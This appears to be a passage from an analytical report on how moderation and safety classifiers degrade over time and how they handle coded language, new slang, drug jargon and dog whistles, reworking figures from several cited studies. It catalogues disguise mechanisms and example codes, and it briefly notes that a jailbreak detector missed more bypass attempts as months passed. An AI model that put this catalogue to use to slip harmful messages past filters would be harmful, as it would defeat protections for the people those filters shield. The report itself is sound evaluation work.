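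Most of the systems had a lower F1 on hateful posts in 2022 than in 2017, and a higher F1 on non-hateful posts. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.7619 to 0.6032. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that models rely too much on older associations, which have more evidence in their training data. A model might take "gammon" to mean ham, for example, and miss its newer use as a political insult.

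GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023 and included text from every year of the test, so this would not be the usual case of a model going out of date. The experiment shows whether a model handles posts from different years equally well, but it provides little evidence about what happens after a training cutoff.

The paper doesn't give the share of hateful posts in each year, but we can estimate it from the scores of a model that failed the task. The calculation that follows is this report's own. FLAN-T5-small, a small open model from Google, had an F1 of zero on hateful posts in all six years. The simplest explanation is that it labeled every post non-hateful. In that case its recall on non-hateful posts was 1 and its precision was simply their share, n. Its F1 on non-hateful posts was then F = 2n / (1 + n), which gives

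n = F / (2 − F)

In 2017, F was 0.6708, so n was 0.505 and the hateful share was 49.5 percent. For the following years, the formula gives 38, 33, 32, 30 and 29 percent. Two other models, mT0-base and mT0-small, also scored zero on hateful posts in some years. The same method gives a hateful share of 51 percent in 2017 using mT0-base and 30 percent in 2022 using mT0-small, so the estimate doesn't depend on one model.

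We can use these shares and GPT-4o's F1 scores to calculate how many posts of each class it labeled correctly and how many errors of each kind it made. F1 for a class equals 2C / (2C + E), where C is the number of correctly labeled posts of that class and E is the total number of missed hateful posts and false positives, so C / E = F1 / (2 × (1 − F1)). For 2017, GPT-4o's two F1 scores imply 1.6 correctly labeled hateful posts and 1.4 correctly labeled non-hateful posts for every error. In 1,000 posts, that makes 400 correctly labeled hateful posts, 350 correctly labeled non-hateful posts and 250 errors. About 495 of the 1,000 posts were hateful, so GPT-4o missed about 95 of them, and the other 155 or so errors were false positives. The table shows these counts for both years.

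| Per 1,000 posts | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, flagged | 400 | 238 |
| Hateful, missed | 95 | 56 |
| Harmless, flagged | 155 | 257 |
| Harmless, passed | 350 | 449 |
| Recall | 81% | 81% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 36% |
| Precision | 72% | 48% |
| F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o detected the same proportion of the hateful posts in both years. If we keep its 2017 recall and false positive rate but use the 2022 share of hateful posts, F1 falls by 0.127 to 0.635, which is 80 percent of the total drop of 0.159. If we instead keep the 2022 rates and restore the 2017 share, the change in share accounts for 88 percent of the drop. The higher false positive rate in 2022 accounts for the rest.

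Di Bonaventura and colleagues illustrate the long-term pattern with mT0-large, whose F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.5045 to 0.3811. But the reconstructed rates show almost no decline in detection, with recall at 49 percent and the false positive rate at 44 percent in both years. Some other models may have declined a little. By the same method, FLAN-T5-large's recall fell from about 79 to 70 percent.

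The data are too limited to show whether such small differences are real. The scores of GPT-4o and several other systems are consistent with a sample of only 120 posts in 2017, compared with 719 in 2022. With about 60 hateful posts in 2017, the margin of error on GPT-4o's recall is roughly ten percentage points either way, which could hide a modest decline or an improvement. The rise in its false positive rate is also small enough to be chance.

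A Persian dataset shows the opposite trend. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) has 1,000 tweets for each year from 2013 to 2022, all labeled by three native speakers. Without any training examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an F1 of 59.9 (out of 100) on the 2013 tweets and 90.6 on the 2022 tweets. Hateful tweets became more common over the decade, which raises F1. But GPT-5's recall also rose, from 66 to 88 percent, which a larger share of hateful tweets can't explain alone. The later tweets were probably easier to classify.

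Bokaei and colleagues also tested a model trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023. It scored 88.4 on tweets from 2022 and 57.9 on tweets from 2013, a gap they say may reflect drift. But a model trained on tweets from all ten years had nearly as wide a gap, scoring 90.3 and 64.0. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the 2013 tweets themselves, which had a more varied vocabulary, and only a few points from the mismatch between training and test years.

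### New topics

A better experiment keeps the share of harmful posts constant. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, using five existing datasets in four languages. They sorted the abusive and non-abusive posts separately by date, then trained models on the oldest 70 percent of each group and tested them on the newest 15 percent, so the training and test sets had the same proportion of abuse as the whole dataset. For comparison, they also trained and tested the same models on random splits.

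The table shows F1 out of 100, averaged over both classes, for the best of the models that they trained on each dataset.

| Dataset | Period | Random split | Chronological split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 87.6 | 74.7 | 12.9 |
| Italian tweets, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
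| Chinese Weibo comments, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |
| English tweets, abuse and hate | 10 days | 92.1 | 91.4 | 0.7 |

On the first dataset, recall for abusive tweets fell from 84.0 to 40.2 percent, while precision rose slightly. The model missed most of the later abuse, but the tweets it flagged were usually abusive. The share of abuse was the same in both splits, so a change in that share does not explain the decline.

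Detection declined largely because many of the abusive tweets in the later period were about contestants on the Australian cooking program *My Kitchen Rules*, which hardly appeared in the training tweets. The show was one of the search terms used to collect the dataset. The model tended to miss tweets that attacked a contestant by name, because it had not learned that the name belonged to a woman or that people were abusing her. It was more likely to catch similar tweets that also contained a word such as "girls". The vocabulary of abuse had not changed much. "Slap" and "horrible" meant the same as before, and the new words were mostly names and hashtags.

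The Chinese dataset was collected by searching for general terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination" instead of current events. Jin and colleagues think this may be why a model's performance on it dropped so little over eight years. They also mention that the dataset covers only sexism, and that Chinese speakers may express abuse differently.

To test whether changing topics caused the loss, Jin and colleagues removed topic-related words from the first dataset. This reduced the loss by only a quarter, from 12.9 to 9.7 points. The loss shrank because F1 fell by 5.9 points on the random split once the model could no longer use the topic words, but by only 2.6 on the chronological split. They conclude that performance declined mostly because topics changed. The error analysis supports this conclusion, but the removal experiment leaves three quarters of the loss unexplained. Some topic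 words probably remained in the data, and other changes may have contributed. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only topics, not language change in general.

OpenAssistant, a general chat model, received only an instruction and no training on these datasets. On the first dataset, it scored 7.2 points higher on the later tweets than on a random sample, perhaps because more of the later tweets contained swear words. This makes it unlikely that the later tweets were simply harder. The trained models did worse on the later tweets because they had learned from tweets about other topics.

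Changing topics could cause the same trouble for a safety classifier. If its training examples about self-harm mention certain apps, drugs or public figures, it may miss a similar message that mentions new ones, even when the writer uses no slang.

### New words

None of these experiments isolates the effect of new vocabulary, because names, subjects and slang all change together. Di Bonaventura and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, which used 341 sentence pairs from NeoBench, an existing collection of Reddit sentences. The second sentence in each pair changes only one word, replacing it with a neologism from 2020 to 2023 that preserves the meaning, such as "long covid", "doomscrolling" or "ice" for vehicles that run on petrol or diesel. A model that understood the new word should give both sentences the same label.

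Six of the 20 systems changed their label in more than 10 percent of pairs. FLAN-T5-large changed its label most often, in 16 percent of pairs, compared with 9.4 percent for GPT-4o. Perspective API changed its label in only 2.9 percent and also had the highest F1. Larger models did not reliably change labels less often. Four systems never changed a label, but three of them gave every sentence the same label, and the fourth rarely produced a usable answer.

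On average, the systems changed their label in 6.5 percent of pairs when the neologism was built from existing words, 6.4 percent when it was entirely new, and 5.3 percent when it was an old word with a new meaning. These rates are too close to show that one kind is harder than another. Old words with new meanings would be the most relevant to coded language, but only about 47 pairs contained one.

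The experiment didn't test replacing one familiar word with another. If the researchers had replaced "car" with "automobile", some models would probably have changed a few labels too, so we can't tell how much of the 9.4 percent is due to the word being new. A changed label can also be a correction, if the model mislabeled the original sentence.

The sentences were also mostly harmless. OpenAI's Moderation API, one of the systems that gave every sentence the same label, had an average F1 of 0.4841. If that label was non-hateful, the formula from the previous experiment implies that only about 6 percent of the sentences were hateful, or roughly 21 of the 341. GPT-4o changed its label in about 32 pairs, so at least a third of those changes would have involved harmless sentences. The result shows that one unfamiliar word can change a model's label, but not how often a new word makes a model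 miss something harmful.

*New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) provides more direct evidence from Chinese posts. Every moderation service and language model tested did worse on posts containing neologisms than on other posts, and more recently released models tended to do better. Posts with neologisms may be harder for other reasons too, but newer models' advantage suggests that the age of the training data matters.

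### Changed labels

A classifier can also appear to decline because people label the test data differently over time. Florio and colleagues recorded a surprisingly large fall in hateful tweets, from 32.5 to 8.6 percent in six months. They suspected that the fall was partly due to the annotators, whose guidelines used examples from earlier years and may have been less helpful for tweets from 2019. If annotators accepted tweets in February that they would have labeled hateful in September, the classifier's false positives would rise even if neither the language nor the classifier had changed.

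Justen and colleagues used the newspaper's own moderation decisions as labels, so the decline they measured could reflect moderators becoming stricter or more lenient during the pandemic, as well as new vocabulary. To separate the two, researchers could have the same annotators label old and new posts in shuffled order, without dates. If a classifier still did worse on the new posts, the cause would be changes in the posts rather than in moderation.

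If an operator has changed the policy on purpose, the lower score is correct, because the classifier still follows the old rules.

### Whether ordinary benchmarks predict performance on dated posts

Developers often choose a classifier by its score on a standard benchmark, a fixed set of usually undated test items. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked their 20 systems on four such hate speech benchmarks and compared the rankings with those from their two experiments. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

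The eight correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19. The researchers conclude that high scores on static benchmarks don't necessarily carry over to changing language, and that the benchmarks are an unreliable guide over time. But the 90 percent confidence intervals of all eight correlations include zero. The interval for the correlation between HateCheck, one of the benchmarks, and the dated Reddit posts is −0.59 to 0.13. With only 20 systems, a correlation must exceed about 0.38 in either direction for its interval to exclude zero. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship, a moderate negative one, and in some cases a weak to moderate positive one.

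The researchers contrast these results with the correlations among the static benchmarks, which average 0.36. But the static benchmarks don't agree with one another very well either. Four of the intervals for their six correlations also include zero, and a single correlation of 0.86 between two benchmarks raises the average considerably.

A classifier can improve on HateCheck without improving on the dated Reddit posts. Developers trained RoBERTa-dyna, for example, in successive rounds on examples that people had written to fool it. Between the first and fourth versions, its F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.95 on HateCheck but stayed at about 0.59 to 0.60 on the Reddit posts. Time may not be the reason, because the posts also differ from HateCheck in their source, their subjects and how people labeled them.

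### Why there is no general rate of decline

Filters don't decline at a fixed yearly rate that an operator could use to schedule replacements. In the results of Jin and colleagues, dividing each loss by the length of the dataset gives about 4.7 points a year for the first English dataset and about 0.1 for the Chinese one. The ten-day dataset gives 25 points a year, but this rate isn't credible because it is extrapolated from a loss of 0.7 points, which is probably noise or a slight difference between the two test sets. How much a classifier loses depends on what happened in the period and on how people collected the data.

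Performance doesn't always fall over time. Thomas and colleagues grouped the results of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by the date of the test material. On later material, both versions did worse at predicting which papers a scientific article cites but better at answering questions about the news. The wider study covers 12 datasets, none of which concerns moderation.

No one appears to have published a test comparing how well a current guard classifier handles coded language in messages dated before and after its training data ends. The closest evidence comes from related problems. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared general answer quality, not safety, and found that models trained on older prompts lost more often to models trained on prompts from the test period as the gap in months grew. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and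 colleagues, 2025) used data from 2023 and found that a fixed detector of attempts to bypass a chat model's safety training missed 0.2 percent of attempts at first and 5.5 percent nine months later.

Such a test for coded language would need messages with reliable dates, labels from people who know the slang of each period, and the same share of harmful messages at every date. It would also have to report recall and the false positive rate separately.

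## Whether models can work out unfamiliar terms

A language model may have learned the meaning of a coded term from its training text. It can also infer the meaning from the rest of the message or from how the term is formed, as with "w33d" or Pig Latin.

A model can't have learned a term in training if the term was coined after its training cutoff. It can still work out some new terms from their context or form, using older knowledge such as what the surrounding words mean or how Pig Latin works. But the form of a code word like "accountant" gives no clue to its coded meaning, and a caption that consists of a single emoji has no surrounding words to provide context.

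A correct answer doesn't show whether a model worked out a term or remembered it. A model that decodes "kermit sewer slide" as "commit suicide" may have matched the sounds, or its training text may have included a news article that explained the phrase. To learn how a model would handle next year's slang, researchers have to test it on terms it can't have seen in training, either ones that appeared after its training cutoff or ones they invent.

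### Decoding familiar terms

In an early test in 2024, Fillies and Paschke asked GPT-4 to decode terms that other researchers had gathered in June 2022 from news articles and social media posts. GPT-4 gave no answer for one emoji, which left 68 terms. Without any context, it decoded 54 of them (79.4 percent), including all 17 respellings into non-words. It misread "le dollar bean", a code for "lesbian", as the Lebanese pound. Fillies and Paschke then supplied an example sentence for each of the 14 failures, and GPT-4 got 13 of those right, which brought the total to 98.5 percent.

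We can't tell from these figures how GPT-4 would have done with new terms because, as the researchers acknowledged, it may have known some of these from media coverage. The prompts also indicated how the terms were coded. One asked what "not see" meant "considering phonetic resemblance", but a filter isn't told that a phrase is a sound-alike, or that it is a code at all. The researchers had revised their prompts on these same terms until GPT-4 got more than half of each class right. And since every item was a code, a model that wrongly found hidden meanings in ordinary words would have lost no points.

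### Words from before and after the cutoff

In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) separated memory from the other routes by testing 21 models on Korean neologisms from before and after each model's training cutoff. They collected 4,271 neologisms and looked for the earliest use of each to date them. The table shows average scores for the 13 commercial models.

| Task | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after the cutoff |
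|---|---|---|
| Define the word on its own | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| Define the word, given one sentence that uses it | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Choose which of four words fits a blank in a sentence | 91.1% | 83.3% |
| Choose how the word was built, from six options | 53.9% | 48.5% |

Without an example sentence, the models failed to define about nine in ten of the newer words. The few they did define probably had parts that gave the meaning away, or were in use before the earliest use the researchers found. One example sentence nearly tripled the score, so context makes up for some of the missing memory. But the models still scored about 20 percentage points higher on the older words when given the same help, which suggests that memory still matters when context is available.

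The fill-in-the-blank scores are much higher, partly because a model can find the answer by ruling out the other three words. A safety filter's task is somewhere in between. The filter has no list of options to choose from, but it needs only enough of the meaning to tell whether the message is harmful, rather than a dictionary definition.

The best commercial models had the same weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training data runs to February 2026, defined 57.5 percent of the older words and 19.5 percent of the newer ones. Kim and colleagues also compared five models year by year and found that each could define only 13 to 30 percent of the words that first appeared in its cutoff year. A word coined a few months before the cutoff has had little time to spread, so few examples of it reach the training data. A model's vocabulary is therefore somewhat older than its cutoff date suggests. Web search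 narrowed this gap but did not close it.

The parts of a word helped reveal its meaning much more in some cases than in others. One Korean term combines the words for "rested" and "youth" and means a young person who is neither working nor looking for work, so its parts provide most of the meaning. Another, *gapbunssa*, means a sudden awkward silence but keeps only one syllable from each of three words, so someone who doesn't know the term has to guess the missing syllables. About half of the colloquial words in the collection were such blends or abbreviations, and colloquial words were the hardest for the models. An example sentence raised scores by 20 or 21 points for colloquial words but only 13 points for institutional terms, most of which are strings of ordinary nouns.

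The researchers left out existing words with new meanings because new meanings are hard to date reliably. Codes like "camping" and "accountant" are such words, and models may do worse on them than on the Korean words because their ordinary meanings are misleading.

Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how terms are formed. In *CNeo-Bench*, they tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese neologisms. Some are numbers that sound like a phrase, such as "886" for "bye-bye". Others split one character into its visual parts and write them as separate characters. Each model had to explain what the terms meant and, for some types, restore the original wording. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, correctly explained 83 percent of the split-character terms but restored only 59 percent. Models often gave a phrase with the same meaning instead of the original.

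A filter can judge a message from a paraphrase, so failing to restore the original wording hardly matters there. But a model that worked out the meaning by reassembling the split character would also have the original wording. Some of the correct descriptions may therefore have come from memory, which would not help with newly split characters. This evidence is thin because the collection contains only 23 split characters. On the 377 terms that replace characters with similar-sounding ones, Kimi-K2.5 did about as well at describing the meaning as at restoring the original wording, although it had an example sentence to help with the restoration.

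### The opioid-slang study

The best test of whether models can use context comes from public health. Researchers who track the opioid crisis through social media usually search for posts containing words from a list, but many slang terms for opioids are also everyday words. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do better than a word list. They prompted each model to reason step by step about whether a tweet referred to opioid use, and then to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

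In the ambiguous-slang task, the models judged tweets from September 2022 that contained an ambiguous word. "Fenty" can mean fentanyl or a makeup brand, and "smack" can mean heroin or a blow. One of the researchers labeled all 492 "fenty" tweets and all 5,895 "smack" tweets by hand. The table uses the paper's detailed counts and treats "unsure" as "no".

| Model | "Fenty": found, of 37 | "Fenty": false alarms | "Smack": found, of 28 | "Smack": false alarms |
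|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 0 | 23 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 33 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 | 3 | 25 | 8 |

A word list that included "smack" would have flagged all 5,895 tweets to find the same 28. Many of the models' false alarms were debatable. All 14 false alarms from GPT-4 and GPT-5 on "smack" were tweets the human labeler had marked "unsure".

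The third word, "lean", can mean a drink made with codeine cough syrup. Over 57,000 tweets contained it, so the researchers ran only GPT-4 and labeled only some of the tweets. GPT-4 found 199 of the 236 opioid-related tweets they labeled, a recall of 84 percent. But they labeled every tweet that GPT-4 flagged and only about 2 percent of those it rejected, and that sample contained seven opioid-related tweets. If the sample is representative, GPT-4 missed roughly 300 more, and its recall on all the tweets was closer to 36 percent. Because this estimate is based on only seven tweets, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 23 percent or as high as 56 percent.

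The lexicon-free task dropped the search words. The models judged 4,062 tweets by people in New York and California, of which 114 were about opioids. The models found between 69 and 97 percent of these, while six published word lists found between 5 and 39 percent. The models' recall may again be too high, because the researchers labeled every tweet GPT-4 had flagged but only samples of the rest, leaving more than 263,000 tweets unlabeled.

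Much of this success probably comes from memory. All four models flagged a tweet about "norcos", a brand-name painkiller that only one of the six lists included. They also flagged a tweet mentioning "actavis" that the human labeler had marked as irrelevant. Actavis is a company that used to make codeine cough syrup, and the researchers concluded that the models were probably right. Both names were in use long before these models' training cutoffs.

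The emergent-slang task was designed to block memory. Carpenter and colleagues took eight slang terms, including "smack", "blues" and "tar", and collected ten opioid-related and ten unrelated tweets for each. They then replaced every slang term with the name of a Pokémon, one of the fictional creatures in Nintendo's games. Before the change, the models labeled between 90 and 100 percent of the 160 tweets correctly. Afterwards, average recall was 0.587 and average precision was 0.981. In whole numbers, a typical model did this:

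| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 opioid-related tweets | 47 | 33 |
| 80 unrelated tweets | 1 | 79 |

Context alone was therefore enough to identify more than half of the relevant tweets. An invented tweet such as "two years off Snorlax and I still get cravings" makes sense only if Snorlax is something addictive. But "out of Snorlax again" could be about almost anything, and a model has no good reason to flag it. Some of the 33 missed tweets may not have contained enough information for anyone to judge.

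Precision would be much lower in ordinary use. Half of the test tweets were about opioids, compared with about 5 in 1,000 of the real "smack" tweets. At that rate, 50 of every 10,000 tweets would be about opioids. A model with the same recall and false positive rate would find 29 of them and raise a little over 100 false alarms, so about one flag in five would be correct. This estimate is rough because the false positive rate is based on about one false alarm per model.

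The test was also easier in some ways than a general filter's job. The prompt told the models to look for opioids, whereas a guard classifier has to consider many kinds of harm at once. The researchers had chosen the prompt using some of the same tweets in their original form. They also presented tweets in series, so a clear use of an invented name in one tweet could have helped a model interpret a vague use in another.

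Missing 33 of 80 posts matters less when the goal is to discover new terms than when it is to catch every message. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a few detected posts can be enough for researchers to notice a new word and then search for the rest.

### Whether invented names behave like slang

Carpenter and colleagues chose Pokémon names because many of them, like much new slang, are blends or slight alterations of existing words. But real drug slang is often connected to the drug. "Fetty" and "oxy" shorten "fentanyl" and "oxycodone", and "tar" describes what some heroin looks like. Pokémon names have no such connection, so models in the test could not rely on clues in the word itself or on a remembered slang meaning. They might do better on real new slang that provides such clues.

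The names also have a meaning of their own, as do existing words that people repurpose as codes, and the models would have learned it in training. A tweet about needing more Snorlax could easily be about a game. The names may therefore be harder to interpret than a nonsense word, which has no innocent meaning.

Researchers could instead ask a language model to invent the slang, but that slang would have its own biases. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, compared 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary with 58,197 slang usages generated by GPT-4o and Llama-3. The human slang was split fairly evenly between new words and new meanings for existing words, while the models mostly coined new words. Human slang was also often about sex and other taboo subjects, while the models' slang tended to be about pleasant topics such as energy and laughter. A test built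 from the models' slang would contain too few words like "smack", which are hard to filter because they also have an ordinary meaning.

The rest of each tweet also stayed the same in the Pokémon test, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues changed only one word per sentence in their neologism test. A real post written two years after a model's cutoff might contain several unfamiliar words, and the names and events that would otherwise help explain them might be unfamiliar too. Context would then be less useful than in these tests.

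### Describing the mechanisms in the prompt

Firoozfar and colleagues tested whether models detect coded language better when the prompt lists ways people disguise words. They used their 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts to test GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4. Each model had to decide whether a post contained coded language and, if so, mark the expression. Of the six prompts they tried, one had no list, four had lists from earlier research, and one had the researchers' own list of 11 classes. All six included the same four worked examples.

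All three models were most accurate with the new list. It raised accuracy over the best earlier list by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 0.9 for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.1 for DeepSeek V4. Two of the earlier lists made all three models less accurate than they were with no list, perhaps because those lists directed attention to some mechanisms at the expense of others.

We can convert the published rates into numbers of posts. About 896 of the 2,000 posts contained coded language.

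| Model | Coded posts found, no list | Coded posts found, new list | False alarms, no list | False alarms, new list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 540 | 692 | 74 | 110 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 644 | 719 | 104 | 159 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 599 | 658 | 107 | 107 |

GPT-5.4 found 152 more coded posts but raised 36 more false alarms, a tradeoff many operators would accept. Sonnet 4.6's tradeoff was worse, with 75 more coded posts and 55 more false alarms. The drawback was clearer when the models had to mark the exact expression. On this task, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 48 to 62 percent, but its precision fell from 79 to 71 percent. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore recommend the method for initial screening but not for automatic enforcement.

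GPT-5.4 improved most on codes that follow a rule, such as Pig Latin. It flagged 59 percent of the posts containing such codes without a list and 95 percent with the new list. The model may have already been able to apply the rules but not tried them without the list. For words and numbers whose meanings people have to learn, such as "9" for a watching parent, the figure rose less, from 56 to 71 percent. These comparisons favor the new list somewhat, because the researchers sorted the posts using that list's own classes.

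The prompt also helped in Chinese, although the researchers didn't adapt it. They tested it on 800 Google Maps reviews that another team had collected and labeled, 392 of which contained coded language. The new list raised recall from 17 to 42 percent for GPT-5.4, from 54 to 79 percent for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.5 to 25.5 percent for DeepSeek V4, with little or no loss of precision. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 still missed more than half of the coded reviews.

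For comparison, Firoozfar and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on the English posts, one using words and the other using short sequences of letters. They put all the posts collected through the same keyword in either the training or the test data, so the classifiers couldn't succeed just by memorizing keywords. Both were about 68 percent accurate, compared with 55 percent for labeling every post as free of coded language. The language models scored between 77 and 84 percent, depending on the prompt.

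This comparison overstates how much better the language models would be at handling new terms. The keywords came partly from earlier studies of coded language, so many of them were probably in the language models' training data, while the simple classifiers had not been trained on them. The posts date from October 2025 to May 2026, but a recent post can contain an old code. Measuring only how well the models work out unfamiliar terms would have required separate scores for expressions that first appeared after each model's training cutoff.

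### Training with the word hidden

Developers can train a classifier to rely almost entirely on context, rather than depend on a general model to use it. In delexicalized training, they replace the suspect word with a blank, and the classifier judges from the rest of the sentence whether the missing word was, for example, a drug name. The blank keeps it from memorizing drug names. If people later adopt a new name but keep talking about the drug in the same way, the rest of the sentence will look much the same.

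Song, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation*, built such a system, called JEDIS, to detect drug jargon without hand-labeled training data. They started with 46 unambiguous drug names, such as "cocaine", and searched millions of sentences from drug-related forums for them. They used each match as a positive example, and used other nouns, from the same sentences and from sentences without any of the 46 names, as negative examples. In "Cocaine was super clean on the nose", for instance, "cocaine" is a positive example and "nose" a negative one. They then blanked out the chosen word in each example and trained a version of BERT on these examples.

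Some of the automatic labels are wrong, because a noun such as "speed" may be a drug name that isn't among the 46. The researchers limited the effect of these errors by using only some of the available negative examples.

A second component of JEDIS does receive the word itself. If p_c is the probability of drug jargon according to the context component and p_w the probability according to the word component, the final estimate is

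p = α · p_c + (1 − α) · p_w

The researchers kept α between 0.90 and 0.99, so context dominated. At lower values, the system relied too heavily on the drug names it had seen in training and missed others.

The JEDIS test used 1,000 sentences from Reddit's drug forums, none of which contained any of the 46 names. Two annotators had found 447 uses of drug jargon in these sentences, covering 178 different terms. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall. The word list in the first row came from Word2Vec, an older method that finds words used in similar ways to known drug names.

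| System | Uses found, of 447 | False alarms | Different terms found, of 178 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec list | 106 | 13 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 354 | 468 | 129 |
| JEDIS | 277 | 139 | 101 |

Most of the words the list flagged were jargon, but it missed three quarters of the jargon in the text. GPT-4o-mini found the most jargon, but more than half of its flags were wrong, even though its prompt included the annotators' guidelines. JEDIS had the best F1, at 0.64, compared with 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.37 for the list. It also did best on sentences from the forum of Silk Road, an online drug market that the FBI closed in 2013. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, so a current model might well do better than JEDIS.

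Removing the word component lowered F1 on the Reddit sentences only from 0.642 to 0.628, so the context component accounted for nearly all of the system's performance. This is good evidence that a classifier can recognize drug jargon from context alone, at least in forums where people often discuss drugs.

The results depend on the starting list. With a random half of the 46 names, recall fell from 62 to 34 percent. When Song and colleagues extended the list with terms that JEDIS had discovered, F1 rose only slightly, to 0.650. When they trained JEDIS on one forum and tested it on the other, F1 fell from 0.642 to 0.592 on the Reddit sentences and from 0.632 to 0.556 on the Silk Road ones, so even the contexts differ somewhat between communities.

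None of these experiments tested JEDIS on later text. The jargon in the test sentences was missing from the 46 names, but the researchers had also trained BERT further on unlabeled text from the same forums, where many of the terms would have appeared. Without that extra training, F1 on Reddit was 0.612, so the method doesn't depend on it heavily. A chronological split would show how long the learned contexts stay useful.

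Some sentences don't provide enough context, however recent the training data is. Song and colleagues give the example "Oh boy do I love ketamine". If "ketamine" is hidden, the missing word could just as well be "Fridays". The word component exists for such cases, but it helps little if the word is new. JEDIS also flagged "alcohol" and "caffeine", because people discuss legal drugs much as they discuss illegal ones. An operator can put both on a list of allowed words. Prescription drugs such as Vyvanse are harder, since people both take them as prescribed and misuse them, and it is often unclear which from a single sentence.

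## Dog whistles: when the meaning depends on the audience

Even a reader who knows a dog whistle may be unable to tell whether a writer is using it, whereas a reader who knows drug slang can usually tell from the sentence whether "smack" means heroin. *ToxiFrench*, a 2025 paper on detecting toxic French comments, gives the example of "Suédois" (Swedes), which some French online groups use as a sarcastic term for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. When asked to explain a comment that something was "no more expensive than teachers and Swedes", GPT-4o-mini described a comparison of prices. *ToxiFrench* adds that a human annotator who didn't know the code would probably make the same mistake.

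### Why the wording is not enough

Mendelsohn and colleagues explain dog whistles using a model by the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready. In this model, a speaker conveys both the content of the message and a persona, the kind of person they present themselves as. Insiders recognize both and combine them to get the coded meaning, while outsiders notice only the content and take the words literally. The speaker can then believably deny the coded meaning by pointing to the literal one, which a person who writes "w33d" can't do because it has no innocent reading.

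Some dog whistles convey only the speaker's persona. A politician who says "wonder-working power" signals a shared faith to evangelical Christians, and neither the phrase's ordinary meaning nor its coded one is hateful. A filter that treated every dog whistle as hate speech would misclassify some of them.

Because the persona matters, a classifier may need to know who is speaking and where. If c stands for that information, the earlier formula for the probability that a text x is harmful becomes

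p(y = 1 | x, c) = Σ_m h(m) · p(m | x, c)

with h(m) again marking the meanings that the policy covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "cosmopolitan" is code in 60 of every 100 posts that use it on an extremist forum, but in only 1 of every 100 on a travel forum. If a tenth of the training posts come from the extremist forum, a classifier that receives only the word learns the average, 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 7 percent. That is far too low for one forum and too high for the other, and more training posts in the same proportions would not help.

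### The glossary and the first tests

In 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues published a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly from the United States, with over 1,000 variant forms. They collected the terms from academic papers, news coverage, blogs and public wikis. Each entry gives the coded meaning, the persona and at least one real example with its context. It also records whether the term belongs to formal, offline speech, as "family values" does, or to informal online speech.

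They used the glossary to test GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model a few years earlier. They had the model complete a sentence saying what a term means. Some prompts first explained what a dog whistle is, and some said that the term "secretly" means something. The table shows how often GPT-3 gave the coded meaning.

| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
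| Definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 had evidently learned more about the codes than its answers showed without a hint, and a filter gets no hint. GPT-3 also did much better on formal terms, explaining them in 56 percent of its answers, compared with 29 percent for online terms. The gap was wider when the researchers asked it to list dog whistles. It produced 69 percent of the glossary's formal terms and 13 percent of the online ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized articles that expose specific terms. If so, it would do best on codes that outsiders had already noticed.

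They also tested the toxicity scorer Perspective API on 7,665 sentences, made by filling the blank in 237 hateful templates with an ordinary group name, a slur or a dog whistle. The sentences with dog whistles scored lowest on toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity.

This shows that the tool relied heavily on the group's name, but it is only indirect evidence about real posts, because people usually put dog whistles in sentences that sound innocent, not in openly hateful ones. Some slurs also scored lower than ordinary group names, perhaps because the tool didn't recognize them as names for groups either.

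### Separating coded from literal uses

A glossary can't show whether a particular post uses a term as code. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) tried using language models to identify coded uses. They searched Reddit comments and US congressional speeches for the glossary's terms and found about 7.1 million passages, many of which used the terms literally.

In a first test, models received 100 sentences, half containing a dog whistle, and had to detect, identify and define it. Google's Gemini did best when the prompt included worked examples. It was 87 percent accurate at saying whether a dog whistle was present, but 73.5 percent when it also had to define the dog whistle. Models sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason, picking out a provocative phrase that wasn't code. Sixty-two crowd workers did worse than every model, with 67 percent accuracy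 on presence and 47 percent on definitions, although they could choose from a list of options.

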